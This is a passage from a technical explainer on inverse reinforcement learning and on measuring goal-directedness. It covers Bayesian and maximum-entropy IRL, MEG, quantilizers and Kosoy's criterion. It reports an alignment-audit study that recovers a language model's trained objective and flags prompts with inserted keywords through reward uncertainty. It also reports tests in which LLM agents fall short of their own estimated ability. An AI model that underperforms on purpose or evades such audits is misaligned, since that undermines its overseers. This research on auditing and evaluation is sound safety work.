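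In the general version of the theory, goals and devices both have simplicity priors. This creates a difficulty like the one Kosoy met with short search programs. A device can be a program that contains a planner and a goal, so describing an agent as a device adds at most the length of the planner to the description. The proposed remedy is to penalise devices for their computation time. But the definition does not penalise agents for the computation they use to plan, so everything might then look like an agent. To compensate, the proposal also doubles the penalty on the length of the goal.

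The experiments were much simpler. A triangle moves up, down, left or right in a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. There are four possible goals, one for each balloon, with equal weights. A device sees only what is directly in front of it and remembers its last move, which gives 24 possible situations and about 10^14 deterministic devices. The triangle was steered along various paths, and the negative log-likelihood of each path was calculated under both hypotheses. A lower value means a better fit, and a difference of 1 changes the odds between the hypotheses by a factor of about 2.7.

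| Path | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Changing its target on the way | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, with probability 0.92 |

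(For the wall-follower, the posterior that the paper prints implies a gap of about 17 instead of 25. The device wins either way.)

The roundabout route to the blue balloon counts as agency because the balloon is hard to reach, so a device would need a lot of luck to get there. The path with the change of target counts as agency only if the prior allows an agent to switch goals. Otherwise, the agent's score rises to 92.1 and the device becomes the better description. Neither hypothesis explains the random moves, since giving each of the four directions a probability of one quarter would score 138.6, better than both.

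These verdicts depend on which goals the observer considers. "It wants to avoid walls" might describe the wall-follower well, but it wasn't among the four goals. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) also notes that the method has been tested only in small gridworlds.

The device mixture and the baseline ξ are both distributions over policies that do not refer to the candidate goal, but the device mixture is a rival predictor of the observed actions, while ξ is used to measure how rarely a random policy does as well. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) replaces the device mixture with uniformly random behaviour and measures how much better a goal predicts what the system does. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) instead drops the goals. It uses a language model to write short programs that might describe an agent's behaviour, then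 weights them by Bayes' rule, allowing a small probability ε that the agent departs from the program.

### Applications in 2025 and 2026

Sampling from the posterior is slow, which long confined Bayesian IRL to small problems. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) train a neural network to approximate the posterior over Q* and derive the rewards from it. They tested the accuracy of its uncertainty estimates on 100 random 8-by-8 gridworlds, with five demonstrations of five steps in each. Its 90 percent intervals contained the true reward in 90 percent of states, compared with 52 percent for AVRIL, an earlier fast method. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the optimal policy 100, policies from the new method scored 71 and those from a slow but more exact sampler scored 75.

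The method also learned to play two Atari games from screen pixels, using 20 demonstrations. It scored 19.7 in Pong and 701 in Space Invaders, compared with 20.0 and 740 for a strong method that estimates a single set of values. Both the gridworld and Atari demonstrators were Boltzmann, so the results show that the uncertainty can be accurate when the likelihood is right, but human demonstrators may not err in the way the Boltzmann model assumes.

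A learner can use the uncertainty to decide which demonstration to request next. Bajgar and colleagues (2025) describe a gridworld with a jail that the agent can't leave. Every action in jail is equally good, so a Boltzmann demonstrator there acts at random. A learner using an earlier method, which requests demonstrations where the demonstrator's actions are hardest to predict, can keep requesting them in the jail forever and learn nothing. With their method, the learner requests demonstrations where it expects to learn most about mistakes in the policy it has inferred so far.

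Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, infer both what each agent wants for itself and how much weight it gives to what the others want. A negative weight means it wants to harm them. Watching one group is generally not enough to separate the two components, because helping a colleague may look the same as enjoying the task. They prove that observing the agents in different groups can resolve this, and test the method on random games and on a version of the cooking game Overcooked with antisocial chefs. As a check, they use the inferred rewards to construct agents with new levels of altruism. When the estimates mix up the two components, agents that are meant to be altruistic can turn out adversarial.

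One of their two methods uses the Boltzmann likelihood and can put a prior on β. The other first infers a distribution over policies from the demonstrations, then a distribution over rewards. This second method uses only a prior on how close to optimal the policies are, and it performed significantly better than methods with stronger assumptions about behaviour.

With real animals, there is no true reward to compare the inferred one with. Jha, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring the evolving objectives that organize animal behavior*, use IRL to infer a small set of objectives that mice switch between while hunting crickets, and to track how the rewards of other mice change as they learn a labyrinth. They checked the models by predicting held-out actions and by generating long stretches of behaviour that reproduced key features of the animals' performance. These tests are evidence that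 the inferred rewards predict behaviour, but a different reward that predicts the same actions would pass them equally well.

### Auditing a language model's objective

In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) applied the Bayesian approach to language models. To test whether a model's training objective could be recovered from its outputs, they started with models whose objective they knew. They trained models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters by reinforcement learning to avoid toxic text, using a toxicity classifier to supply the reward. They then gave the original and trained versions of each model the same prompts and collected pairs of continuations of about 20 tokens.

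The inference doesn't use Q*, because the authors treat each continuation as a single action. The reward is a weighted sum of features from the model's internal representation of the text, with a Gaussian prior on the weights. Its likelihood is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that the trained model's continuation o⁺ beats the original model's o⁻ is

P(o⁺ beats o⁻) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α (r(o⁺) − r(o⁻))))

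This is the Boltzmann formula for a choice between two options, with α in place of β. It recovers only the difference that the training made, so an objective that the two models share would not show up in the comparison.

The inferred reward scored the trained model's continuation higher in 75 percent of pairs for the 1-billion-parameter Llama model and in 77 percent for the 8-billion-parameter model. The chance that it scored a non-toxic text above a toxic one was 83 percent for the smaller model and 92 percent for the larger. In a second test, with a reward for helpfulness, it ranked 73 percent of pairs correctly for both models.

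They also inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts to test whether uncertainty about the reward could be used to detect them. The variance of the inferred reward distinguished outputs with these keywords from clean ones with a score of 0.86 to 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The mean reward scored 0.63 to 0.70, and the toxicity classifier did hardly better than chance. This is direct evidence that the full posterior contains useful information that a single best reward lacks.

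The most demanding check was to retrain the original model on the inferred reward. The data were split into five rounds, and the posterior from each round served as the prior for the next. A model trained on the reward from the first round learned to avoid toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". Models trained on the rewards from later rounds wrote fluent text, and their toxicity fell about as much as it did with training on the true reward.

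Bou and colleagues take the posterior's narrowing from round to round as evidence that ambiguity about the objective is shrinking. That holds only within the family of rewards they consider, because a posterior over weighted sums of fixed features will usually narrow with more data even if the true objective isn't such a sum. Splitting the data into rounds shouldn't matter in itself, since exact Bayesian updating gives the same posterior whether the data arrive in one batch or in five. The retraining test is stronger evidence because a reward can fail it, as the first round's did.

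## Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

Maximum-entropy IRL derives a model of the demonstrator from averages over the demonstrations, such as the minutes, miles of motorway and left turns in a typical trip. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed the method to model taxi drivers' routes. Bayesian IRL instead starts by assuming how the demonstrator picks each action.

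### From average features to exp(reward)

The *feature counts* f(τ) of a trajectory τ are the totals of each feature along it. The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of the features, so a trajectory earns θ·f(τ), where θ is the list of unknown weights. A learner whose average feature counts equal the demonstrator's therefore earns the same average reward, whatever the true weights are. Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng based an earlier method on this fact in 2004.

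Many kinds of behaviour have the same averages, however. Suppose the commuter has three routes, which take 20, 30 and 40 minutes, and the observer knows only that her trips average 25 minutes. All three of these distributions fit:

| 20 minutes | 30 minutes | 40 minutes | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0% | 1.00 |
| 75% | 0% | 25% | 0.81 |
| 61.6% | 26.8% | 11.6% | 1.30 |

Ziebart and colleagues choose the distribution with the greatest *entropy*, H = −Σ P(τ) log P(τ), which measures how uncertain the outcome is. They argue that any other choice would attribute preferences to the demonstrator that the averages don't support. The first row, for example, implies that she never takes the slowest route.

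To maximise H, one adds a multiplier for each constraint: θ for the feature averages and μ for the requirement that probabilities sum to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to each P(τ) to zero gives

−log P(τ) − 1 + θ·f(τ) + μ = 0

and therefore

P(τ) = exp(θ·f(τ)) / Z(θ), where Z(θ) = Σ_τ exp(θ·f(τ))

The multipliers θ are the reward weights. Trajectories with equal rewards are equally probable, and one extra unit of reward makes a trajectory e times as probable. The third row of the table has this form, with a weight of −0.083 per minute.

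One can reach the same weights by maximum likelihood. If f̄ is the demonstrator's average feature count, the average log-probability of the demonstrations is

L(θ) = θ·f̄ − log Z(θ)

The derivative of log Z(θ) is the average feature count that the model predicts, so

∇L(θ) = f̄ − Σ_τ P(τ) f(τ)

This gradient is the observed feature counts minus the expected ones. It is zero exactly when the averages match, and L has no other peaks, so following the gradient uphill finds the weights. When θ is zero, the three routes are equally probable and the model predicts 30 minutes. The gradient is 25 − 30 = −5, so the weight on minutes falls until it settles at −0.083.

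A road network has too many trajectories to list, so the algorithm works backwards from the destination to find the probability of each action in each state, then forwards to calculate how often the model visits each state.

The choice of features matters because a separate feature for every state-action pair would let the method reproduce any policy, and the reward would again be contrived.

### When outcomes are random

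So far each action has had a certain result. For random outcomes, Ziebart and colleagues multiplied the formula by the probabilities of the transitions:

P(τ) ≈ exp(θ·f(τ)) / Z(θ) · Π_t P(s_t+1 | s_t, a_t)

They offered this as an approximation for cases in which randomness has little effect on behaviour. In other cases it can be badly wrong. Suppose the commuter has no traffic report, and the motorway is equally likely to take 20 minutes when clear or 50 when jammed, while the back road takes 30. With a weight of −0.1 per minute, the motorway gets ½e⁻² + ½e⁻⁵ = 0.071 and the back road gets e⁻³ = 0.050. The formula predicts that she takes the motorway 59 percent of the time, although it is five minutes slower on average. It also implies that 95 percent of her motorway trips are clear, as if her preferences affected the traffic.

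*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) traces the problem to the entropy of whole trajectories, which is the sum of the uncertainty in the agent's choices and the uncertainty in how the environment responds. Maximising this sum favours actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes.

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, maximise only the first part, the *causal entropy*. It is the expected sum of −log π(a_t | s_t), discounted where rewards are, and it conditions each action only on what the agent has seen by then. With the same constraint on average features, the solution is a policy that satisfies the *soft Bellman equations*:

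Q_soft(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) · V_soft(s′)

V_soft(s) = log Σ_a exp(Q_soft(s, a))

π(a | s) = exp(Q_soft(s, a) − V_soft(s))

The soft Bellman equation replaces the largest Q in the ordinary Bellman equation with the logarithm of the sum of exp(Q) over actions, which acts as a softened maximum. If two actions have Q-values of 5 and 0, V_soft is 5.007, and if both have Q-values of 5, it is 5.69. V_soft equals the average Q, weighted by the probability of each action, plus the entropy of the choice, so the demonstrator in effect maximises reward plus a bonus for acting randomly.

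The new formula averages over next states before taking the exponential, so a lucky outcome no longer gets more weight than its probability warrants. In the example, the motorway's weight is e⁻³·⁵ = 0.030, compared with 0.050 for the other route, and the predicted share of motorway trips falls to 38 percent. The old and new formulas agree when outcomes are certain.

To fit the weights, one solves the soft Bellman equations for the current θ, computes the expected feature counts and takes a step along the same gradient as before. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey prove that the resulting policy has the smallest worst-case prediction loss of any policy that uses only the feature averages and the known dynamics, a guarantee the 2008 approximation lacks.

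They also tested whether a controller optimised for the inferred cost function could outperform a flawed demonstrator. They added noise to a controller for a simulated helicopter, recorded five attempts to hover and inferred a cost function from them. The resulting optimal controller always did at least as well as the demonstrations under the true cost, and often better. A rival method that looks for a cost function under which the demonstrations are optimal did poorly because no such cost function existed.

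The maximum-likelihood version also works with rewards that aren't weighted sums, such as the output of a neural network. Gleave and Toyer note that the argument from matching features then no longer applies, though the method still seems to work well in practice. Researchers have used such versions to learn rewards from pixels and to control simulated robots.

### How the demonstrator differs from the one in Bayesian IRL

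The demonstrator in Bayesian IRL chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(β Q*), and the one in maximum-causal-entropy IRL with probability proportional to exp(Q_soft). Q* is calculated assuming that the demonstrator chooses optimally from the next step on, whereas Q_soft is calculated assuming that it keeps choosing in the same random way. If there is only one decision, the two models are the same, and the overall size of θ has the same effect as β.

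With several decisions, the probabilities under Q* and Q_soft can differ even when every route is equally good. Ziebart and colleagues give the example of a driver going from A to B, who chooses at A between path 3 and a road that later forks into paths 1 and 2. Under Q* both options are worth the same, so path 3 gets 50 percent and paths 1 and 2 get 25 percent each. Under Q_soft the road with the fork is worth log 2 more because it leaves a choice open, and each path gets a third. Under Q*, the probabilities also change for the return trip because the driver meets the forks in a different order, and the best policy may not be the most probable one.

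But counting paths has a drawback too. Adding a fourth path almost identical to path 1 would raise the probability of taking the forked road from two thirds to three quarters, though the driver's real options would hardly change.

Maximum-entropy IRL also differs from Bayesian IRL in returning a point estimate, a single set of weights θ, rather than a posterior. One could get a posterior from the same model of the demonstrator by putting a prior on θ and using the soft policy as the likelihood. In the 2008 paper, allowing for sampling error in the feature averages already makes the estimate the most probable θ under what amounts to a Laplacian prior, though this is still a point estimate.

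### The taxi experiment

Ziebart and colleagues compared the two demonstrators on 12 weeks of GPS data from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, who covered more than 100,000 miles. This was the largest IRL problem the researchers knew of. They divided the data into about 13,000 trips, discarded about 30 percent as too short, circular or noisy, and trained on a fifth of the rest, which left 7,403 trips for testing.

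The road network had over 300,000 segments, described by 22 features for road type, speed, number of lanes and turns. Turning onto a road always has the same result, so the problem with random outcomes didn't arise. Each model had to predict a driver's route from its start and destination.

| Model | Distance shared with the real route | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
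| Fastest route by road speed | 72.4% | 43.1% | – |
| Maximum-margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% | – |
| exp(Q*), most probable route | 77.3% | 50.4% | −7.91 |
| exp(Q*), cheapest route | 77.7% | 50.8% | – |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% | −6.85 |

The maximum-entropy model was significantly better on every measure, but its lead in predicting the route was small. Its lead in log-probability was larger, since it assigned the real routes almost three times the probability, on a geometric average, that the model with Q* did. The experiment fitted a single set of weights for each model, so it compares the two models of the demonstrator but does not test Bayesian inference itself.

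### Maximum-entropy goal-directedness

IRL infers which goal best explains an agent's behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues use the same framework to measure how well a goal explains it, which is closer to Kosoy's original question. Their measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), follows Dennett's idea that one may ascribe a goal to a system when doing so helps to predict it.

An agent can pursue a goal without being good at it, so the measure has to allow for every level of competence. For each expected utility that some policy attains, they take the policy with the greatest causal entropy that attains exactly that much. In an MDP there is one such policy per level, and it is the soft policy π_β that results from multiplying the rewards by β. The score of the observed policy π* is how much better the best of these policies predicts its actions than uniformly random choice does:

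MEG_U(π*) = max_β E_π* [ Σ_t ( log π_β(a_t | s_t) − log(1/|A|) ) ]

where |A| is the number of available actions. For example, a mouse sees cheese to its left or right and goes towards it 80 percent of the time. The best prediction is also 80 percent, with an average log-probability of −0.50, against −0.69 for a coin toss. The score is therefore 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69.

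Maximising over β makes the score independent of the units of utility. If β were fixed at 1, with a utility of +1 for the cheese and −1 for its absence, the average log-probability for the perfect mouse would be −0.13. Doubling both utilities would change it to −0.018, although the preference is the same.

When the goal is unknown, the score is the maximum over a class of utility functions. The class may contain every function of some chosen variables, such as where the agent ends up. MacDermott and colleagues prove four properties:

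- Adding a constant to the utility function or multiplying it by any nonzero number leaves the score unchanged. The number can be negative, so an agent that does the opposite of a goal also scores highly.
- The score is never negative. It is zero for a uniformly random policy and reaches its upper limit, log |A| summed over the decisions, when the policy is the only optimal one.
- A system that can't affect the utility scores zero.
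- If the agent can affect a distant outcome only through some nearer one, it is at least as goal-directed towards the nearer one. An agent with goals for next week must therefore also appear to have goals for tomorrow.

To compute the score for a known utility function, the algorithm solves the soft Bellman equations for some β, then compares the expected utility of π* with that of π_β. It raises β if π* does better and lowers it otherwise. The prediction score has a single peak in β, so repeating these steps finds the maximum. For an unknown utility function, the algorithm also adjusts the parameters of a neural network that represents the utility. That search can stop at a local maximum, so the result is only a lower bound on the score.

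The experiments used CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid with a cliff along the top row and a goal in the top right corner. The goal is worth +10, a cliff square −10 and any other square −1. With probability 0.3, wind pushes the agent one square towards the cliff. The first experiment used an ε-greedy agent. As ε rose from 0.1 to 0.3 and then 0.5, the agent's score for the true reward fell from 2.4 to 0.95 and then 0.20, and its score for the best utility function the network found fell from 26.1 to 11.0 and then 2.9.

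In the second experiment, the agent was optimal, but the goal region grew from one square to four.

| Squares in the goal region | Score for the true reward | Score with the utility unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

MacDermott and colleagues conclude that doing well at an easier goal is weaker evidence of trying to achieve it. The random-policy criterion also treats it as weaker evidence, because a larger share of random policies do well at an easier goal. MacDermott and colleagues' score doesn't always fall as the goal gets easier, and it rises slightly from three squares to four. With one square, the network also scored below the true reward, which can happen because the network's score is a lower bound.

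The scores with unknown utility stay high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares. A utility function that rewards only those squares predicts its path better than the true reward does. Because the measure has no penalty for complexity, using it to infer goals can yield a goal that is too specific.

The score also drops sharply, from 37.8 for an optimal agent to 2.4 for an ε-greedy agent with ε = 0.1. This is likely because an ε-greedy agent makes serious mistakes as readily as harmless ones, and the soft policy can match that only by becoming more random everywhere. A low score may therefore mean that the agent errs in a way the model doesn't account for.

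If the class of utility functions is broad enough, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score with respect to its own actions. This is the same problem of contrived utility functions again. MacDermott and colleagues avoid it by measuring goals only over variables that exclude the actions. They mention a complexity penalty, which Kosoy chose, as an alternative. Excluding the actions helps less when the states reveal them, as they often do in a grid.

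They don't discuss Kosoy's measure. They consider the work of Orseau and colleagues the closest to their own, but think MEG has the advantages of applying to any variables in a causal model and possibly scaling better, because it can use neural networks. They have more objections to *Discovering Agents*, a 2023 paper by Zachary Kenton and colleagues that defines an agent as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions had different effects. That method gives only a yes or no, and the answer can depend on which variables the modeller labels as mechanisms. But they concede that testing a system under such changes could separate true goals from spurious ones, whereas MEG uses only behaviour in the usual conditions.

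### Criticism and tests on language models

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object to MEG with variations on the mouse example. In one, a black hole replaces the cheese and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes, so random behaviour is also optimal. They suggest that the result depends on how one draws the causal model. But the definition of MEG settles this case. All policies have the same expected utility, so the one with the greatest entropy is uniformly random and the score is zero.

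Their objection about the detail of goals is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and its behaviour in one maze can fit all three. They also point out that MEG treats the rest of the world as a fixed random environment. If two mice compete, each one's best move depends on what it thinks the other will do, and the computation quickly becomes intractable. They conclude that goal-directedness is a measure of how well a formal model fits a system, rather than an objective property. MacDermott and colleagues claim little more, since they describe MEG as the evidence of goal-directedness that a chosen set of variables provides.

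Tom Everitt, who also worked on MEG, has since criticised it for a different reason. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, argue that earlier measures confuse a lack of motivation with a lack of ability. They propose

GD = (R − R₀) / (R_c − R₀)

where R is the agent's average return, R₀ is the return from random actions, and R_c is the best return possible for an agent with the same capabilities. If random play earns 10, the agent earns 16 and it could have earned 18, GD is 0.75.

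The researchers tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2025. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using a ruler whose readings had an error of about 10 percent. To estimate R_c, they first asked each model to measure a single block, then simulated how tall a tower it could build with that accuracy.

Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and started building without doing so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the highest scores, and the models ranked in roughly the same order across four tasks. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its performance, but not to the level of its estimated ability. The test covers only goals stated in the prompt, so it can't detect a goal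 the model acquired in training.

An agent may also fail because it has false beliefs. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) explains a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Everitt that an observer who knows an agent's utility function can recover its model of the world by gradually varying its environment and noting where the agent switches from one action to another. If the goal is unknown too, inferring the agent's beliefs from its behaviour requires further assumptions. For example, a commuter who avoids the motorway may dislike motorways or distrust the traffic report.

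Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, therefore examined the model's internals. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, navigate grids presented as text. The share of optimal moves fell from 97 percent on 7-by-7 grids to 79 percent on 15-by-15 grids. A key that opened nothing distracted the model, which picked it up in 17 percent of runs. Moves towards the key made up 75 percent of the model's mistaken moves.

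The researchers then trained a small neural network to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activations. It identified about 70 percent of the squares correctly. On average, 58 percent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were optimal on the reconstructed one, which suggests that many errors came from the model representing the grid inaccurately rather than from a failure to pursue the goal. Some of these matches must be due to chance, since there are only four moves and often more than one is optimal. Altering the activations in a single layer didn't change the model's behaviour, so it remains unclear whether the model uses the information from which the grid was reconstructed.

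## The likelihood that the random-policy criterion implies

Bayesian and maximum-entropy IRL both derive a likelihood from a model of how the demonstrator acts, whereas the random-policy criterion starts from a score. *PreDCA* weights each utility function U by 2^−K(U) / T_U, which includes a simplicity prior but no explicit probability that an agent with goal U would follow the observed policy. One can work backwards from the weight to that probability, and then to the kind of agent for which the rule would be correct. This reconstruction is not part of Kosoy's proposal.

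### From a weight to a probability

Write T_U(π) for the tail probability of any policy π, so that T_U is short for T_U(π*). The baseline probability of the observed policy, ξ(π*), doesn't depend on U. Multiplying every weight by it therefore leaves the odds between utility functions unchanged:

Pr[U] ∝ 2^−K(U) · ξ(π*) / T_U(π*)

This is Bayes' rule if the fraction on the right is the probability of π* given U. But the probabilities of all the policies have to add up to 1, and these fractions generally add up to more. Their sum is

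Z_U = Σ_π ξ(π) / T_U(π)

so the likelihood is

P(π | U) = ξ(π) / (Z_U · T_U(π))

and the posterior is proportional to 2^−K(U) / (Z_U · T_U). The rule in *PreDCA* leaves out Z_U. Anyone who uses it is in effect doing exact Bayesian inference with a prior of 2^−K(U) · Z_U, which favours utility functions with a large Z_U.

Any other function of the policy alone would have cancelled just as ξ(π*) does, but the baseline is the natural choice because it makes an agent with nothing to gain follow a random policy drawn from the baseline. Under a constant utility function, every policy has a tail probability of 1, so Z_U is 1 and the likelihood is ξ itself. The hypotheses therefore include having no goal, which predicts the baseline, much as the theory of Orseau and colleagues includes the mixture of devices. Up to a constant factor, the odds of U against no goal are 2^(g − K(U)) / Z_U, so the score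 g − K(U) is the base-2 logarithm of these odds, apart from Z_U and an additive constant.

### How large Z_U can be

If there are N equally likely policies and no two have the same value, the k-th best has a baseline probability of 1/N and a tail probability of k/N. Its fraction is 1/k, and

Z_U = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N

which is the harmonic number H_N, roughly ln N + 0.58. For the commuter's four policies and the goal of saving time, Z_U is 25/12, or about 2.1. For a million policies it is 14.4.

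With ties or an uneven baseline, one can group the policies into levels of equal value, from the best down. Let C_1 be the baseline probability of the best level, C_2 that of the best two levels together, and so on to C_m = 1. The policies on level j have a total probability of C_j − C_{j−1} (with C_0 = 0) and a tail probability of C_j, so

Z_U = Σ_j (1 − C_{j−1} / C_j)

The first term is 1. Each of the others is at most ln(C_j / C_{j−1}), because 1 − x never exceeds ln(1/x). These logarithms add up to ln(1/C_1), since the intermediate terms cancel. Writing C for C_1, the probability that a random policy is optimal for U,

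Z_U ≤ 1 + ln(1/C)

If C is 2^−100, Z_U is at most 70.3, so dividing by it lowers a score that can reach 100 bits by at most about 6 bits. Squaring C doubles the highest possible score but raises the maximum correction by only about one bit.

Z_U affects which goal the observer infers only if it differs between utility functions. In the earlier example with ten situations, Z_U is 5.06 for saving time and 4.76 for liking the back road, so the correction changes the odds for liking the back road from 114 to 1 to about 121 to 1. The correction can matter more when one goal has many levels and the other has few. No term in the sum exceeds 1, so Z_U is at most the number of levels. An all-or-nothing contrived function has two levels and a Z_U below 2. The correction gives it about 5 bits over a finely graded goal whose Z_U is close to 70, which is enough to reverse a close ranking but not a difference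 of 60 bits.

Z_U can also be infinite. If the values of random policies vary continuously, T_U is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the average of 1/T_U diverges. The same happens if the baseline contains better and better policies but no best one, as in ADAM for any goal that computable policies can approach but never achieve. *PreDCA*'s rule can still rank utility functions in these cases, because the observed policy's tail probability is positive whenever its baseline probability is. But no probability distribution over policies has the form ξ(π) / T_U(π), so the ranking no longer comes from a likelihood of this kind.

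### A demonstrator with an unknown threshold

The likelihood describes an agent that picks a policy at random from the baseline, restricted to the policies it considers good enough. The observer doesn't know how good a policy must be for the agent to accept it.

To see this, suppose the agent accepts any policy on levels 1 to j. It then follows a policy π from one of those levels with probability ξ(π) / C_j, and never follows a worse one. Give this threshold a weight of

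w_j = 1 − C_j / C_{j+1} for j < m, and w_m = 1

A policy on level k is acceptable under thresholds k to m. Adding up its probabilities under those thresholds, with these weights, gives

ξ(π) · [ (1/C_k − 1/C_{k+1}) + (1/C_{k+1} − 1/C_{k+2}) + … + 1/C_m ] = ξ(π) / C_k

because all the terms but the first cancel. C_k is the tail probability of π, so this is the fraction ξ(π) / T_U(π) again. The weights themselves add up to Z_U, and dividing by it turns them into probabilities. For the commuter who wants to save time, they are:

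| Longest average trip she accepts | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 22 minutes | 1/2 | 24% |
| 26 minutes | 1/3 | 16% |
| 30 minutes | 1/4 | 12% |
| 34 minutes (any policy) | 1 | 48% |

She follows the traffic report every time if her limit is 22 minutes, half the time if it is 26, and so on, which comes to 48 percent overall.

When many levels are close together, w_j is close to ln(C_{j+1} / C_j). An agent that accepts only the best half, quarter or eighth of policies is selective by one, two or three bits, and each extra bit has about the same weight, ln 2. If C is 2^−100, each bit gets about 1 percent of the probability and complete indifference gets 1.4 percent. So the criterion has no rationality parameter because it already contains a prior over how selective the agent is, with probability spread almost evenly over the possible number of bits.

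Whether people choose in this way is an empirical question. The model fits someone who tries habits until one is good enough and then keeps it. It fits less well when someone improves a policy piece by piece, because they can reach policies that a random search would almost never find.

### Quantilizers and Boltzmann demonstrators

With the threshold fixed, this demonstrator is a *quantilizer*, which ranks options by utility and picks at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed quantilizers as a safer design for AI systems than expected utility maximisers. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the proposal, gives the example of a maximiser whose task is to win money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*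 (Carey, 2019) takes the base distribution from human demonstrations and, for tasks with many steps, treats whole policies as the options. With q = 1 the quantilizer imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches 0 it chooses the best option in the distribution. It never chooses an option more than 1/q times as often as the base distribution does, which limits the harm it can do by exploiting a badly specified utility function.

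The base distribution corresponds to ξ, and the threshold at level j corresponds to q = C_j. If q falls partway through a level, a quantilizer needs a rule for tied options. Carey orders them arbitrarily, while *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) divides the remaining probability among them in proportion to the base distribution. The threshold demonstrator needs no such rule because it always accepts or rejects a whole level.

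*When to use quantilization* explains Taylor's result that quantilizing gives the highest expected utility if an agent may not choose any option more than 1/q times as often as the base distribution ξ does. If the limit is instead on the relative entropy between the agent's distribution and ξ, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities, the best distribution is proportional to ξ(π) · exp(β V_U(π)), a Boltzmann distribution over policies. Both kinds of agent thus trade utility against distance from a baseline, but they measure that distance differently.

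The Boltzmann demonstrator in Bayesian IRL also differs in choosing separately in each situation. Suppose the commuter chooses a road for clear mornings and a road for jammed ones in this way, with β still 0.1 per minute.

| Policy | Average minutes | Unknown threshold | Boltzmann |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the report | 22 | 48% | 64% |
| Always the motorway | 26 | 24% | 9% |
| Always the back road | 30 | 16% | 24% |
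| The opposite of the report | 34 | 12% | 3% |

The Boltzmann demonstrator is more likely to always take the back road than to always take the motorway, although the back road is slower on average. This is because a wrong choice adds 20 minutes on a jammed morning but only 10 on a clear one, and the model doesn't account for clear mornings being four times as common. The threshold demonstrator compares whole policies, so its choice does depend on how often each situation occurs.

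On the other hand, the threshold demonstrator, like the score g, depends only on how policies rank. If the motorway in a jam took three hours instead of 50 minutes, "always the motorway" would drop in the ranking, but the size of the delay would otherwise make no difference. A Boltzmann demonstrator would become much less likely to make the mistake.

The two models also predict different patterns of mistakes. Suppose the commuter distinguishes 1,000 equally common situations and all policies are equally likely under the baseline. A Boltzmann demonstrator who picks the faster road with 90 percent probability in each situation will almost always pick it in 870 to 930 of them. Under the threshold model, 100 mistakes are nearly as probable as none. An observer could get a similar spread from the Boltzmann model by putting a prior on β.

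If the baseline is a simplicity prior, the threshold demonstrator also prefers simple policies among those it accepts. A single bad habit that causes 100 mistakes is then much more probable than 100 unrelated lapses. The standard Boltzmann model gives both the same probability if they lose the same amount of reward in each situation, so the threshold model is arguably closer to how people make mistakes.

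### The tail probability as a p-value

One can also read T_U as a *p-value*, without any model of the agent. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if some null hypothesis is true. Here the result is the policy's value under U, and the null hypothesis is that π* came from the baseline ξ, so that the goal U had no part in producing it.

A p-value is valid if, for every ε, the probability under the null hypothesis that it is at most ε is itself at most ε. The policies with T_U(π) ≤ ε are those on the top levels, down to the last level j with C_j ≤ ε. Their total probability is C_j, which is at most ε, so T_U is a valid p-value.

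An observer who tries out many goals will find one for which a random policy looks impressive. The complexity penalty corrects for this. A score of g − K(U) ≥ c means that T_U ≤ 2^(−K(U) − c), and for a single goal this happens to a random policy with probability at most 2^(−K(U) − c). The probability that it happens for at least one goal is no greater than the sum over all goals:

Pr_{π∼ξ}[ g − K(U) ≥ c for some U ] ≤ Σ_U 2^(−K(U) − c) ≤ 2^−c

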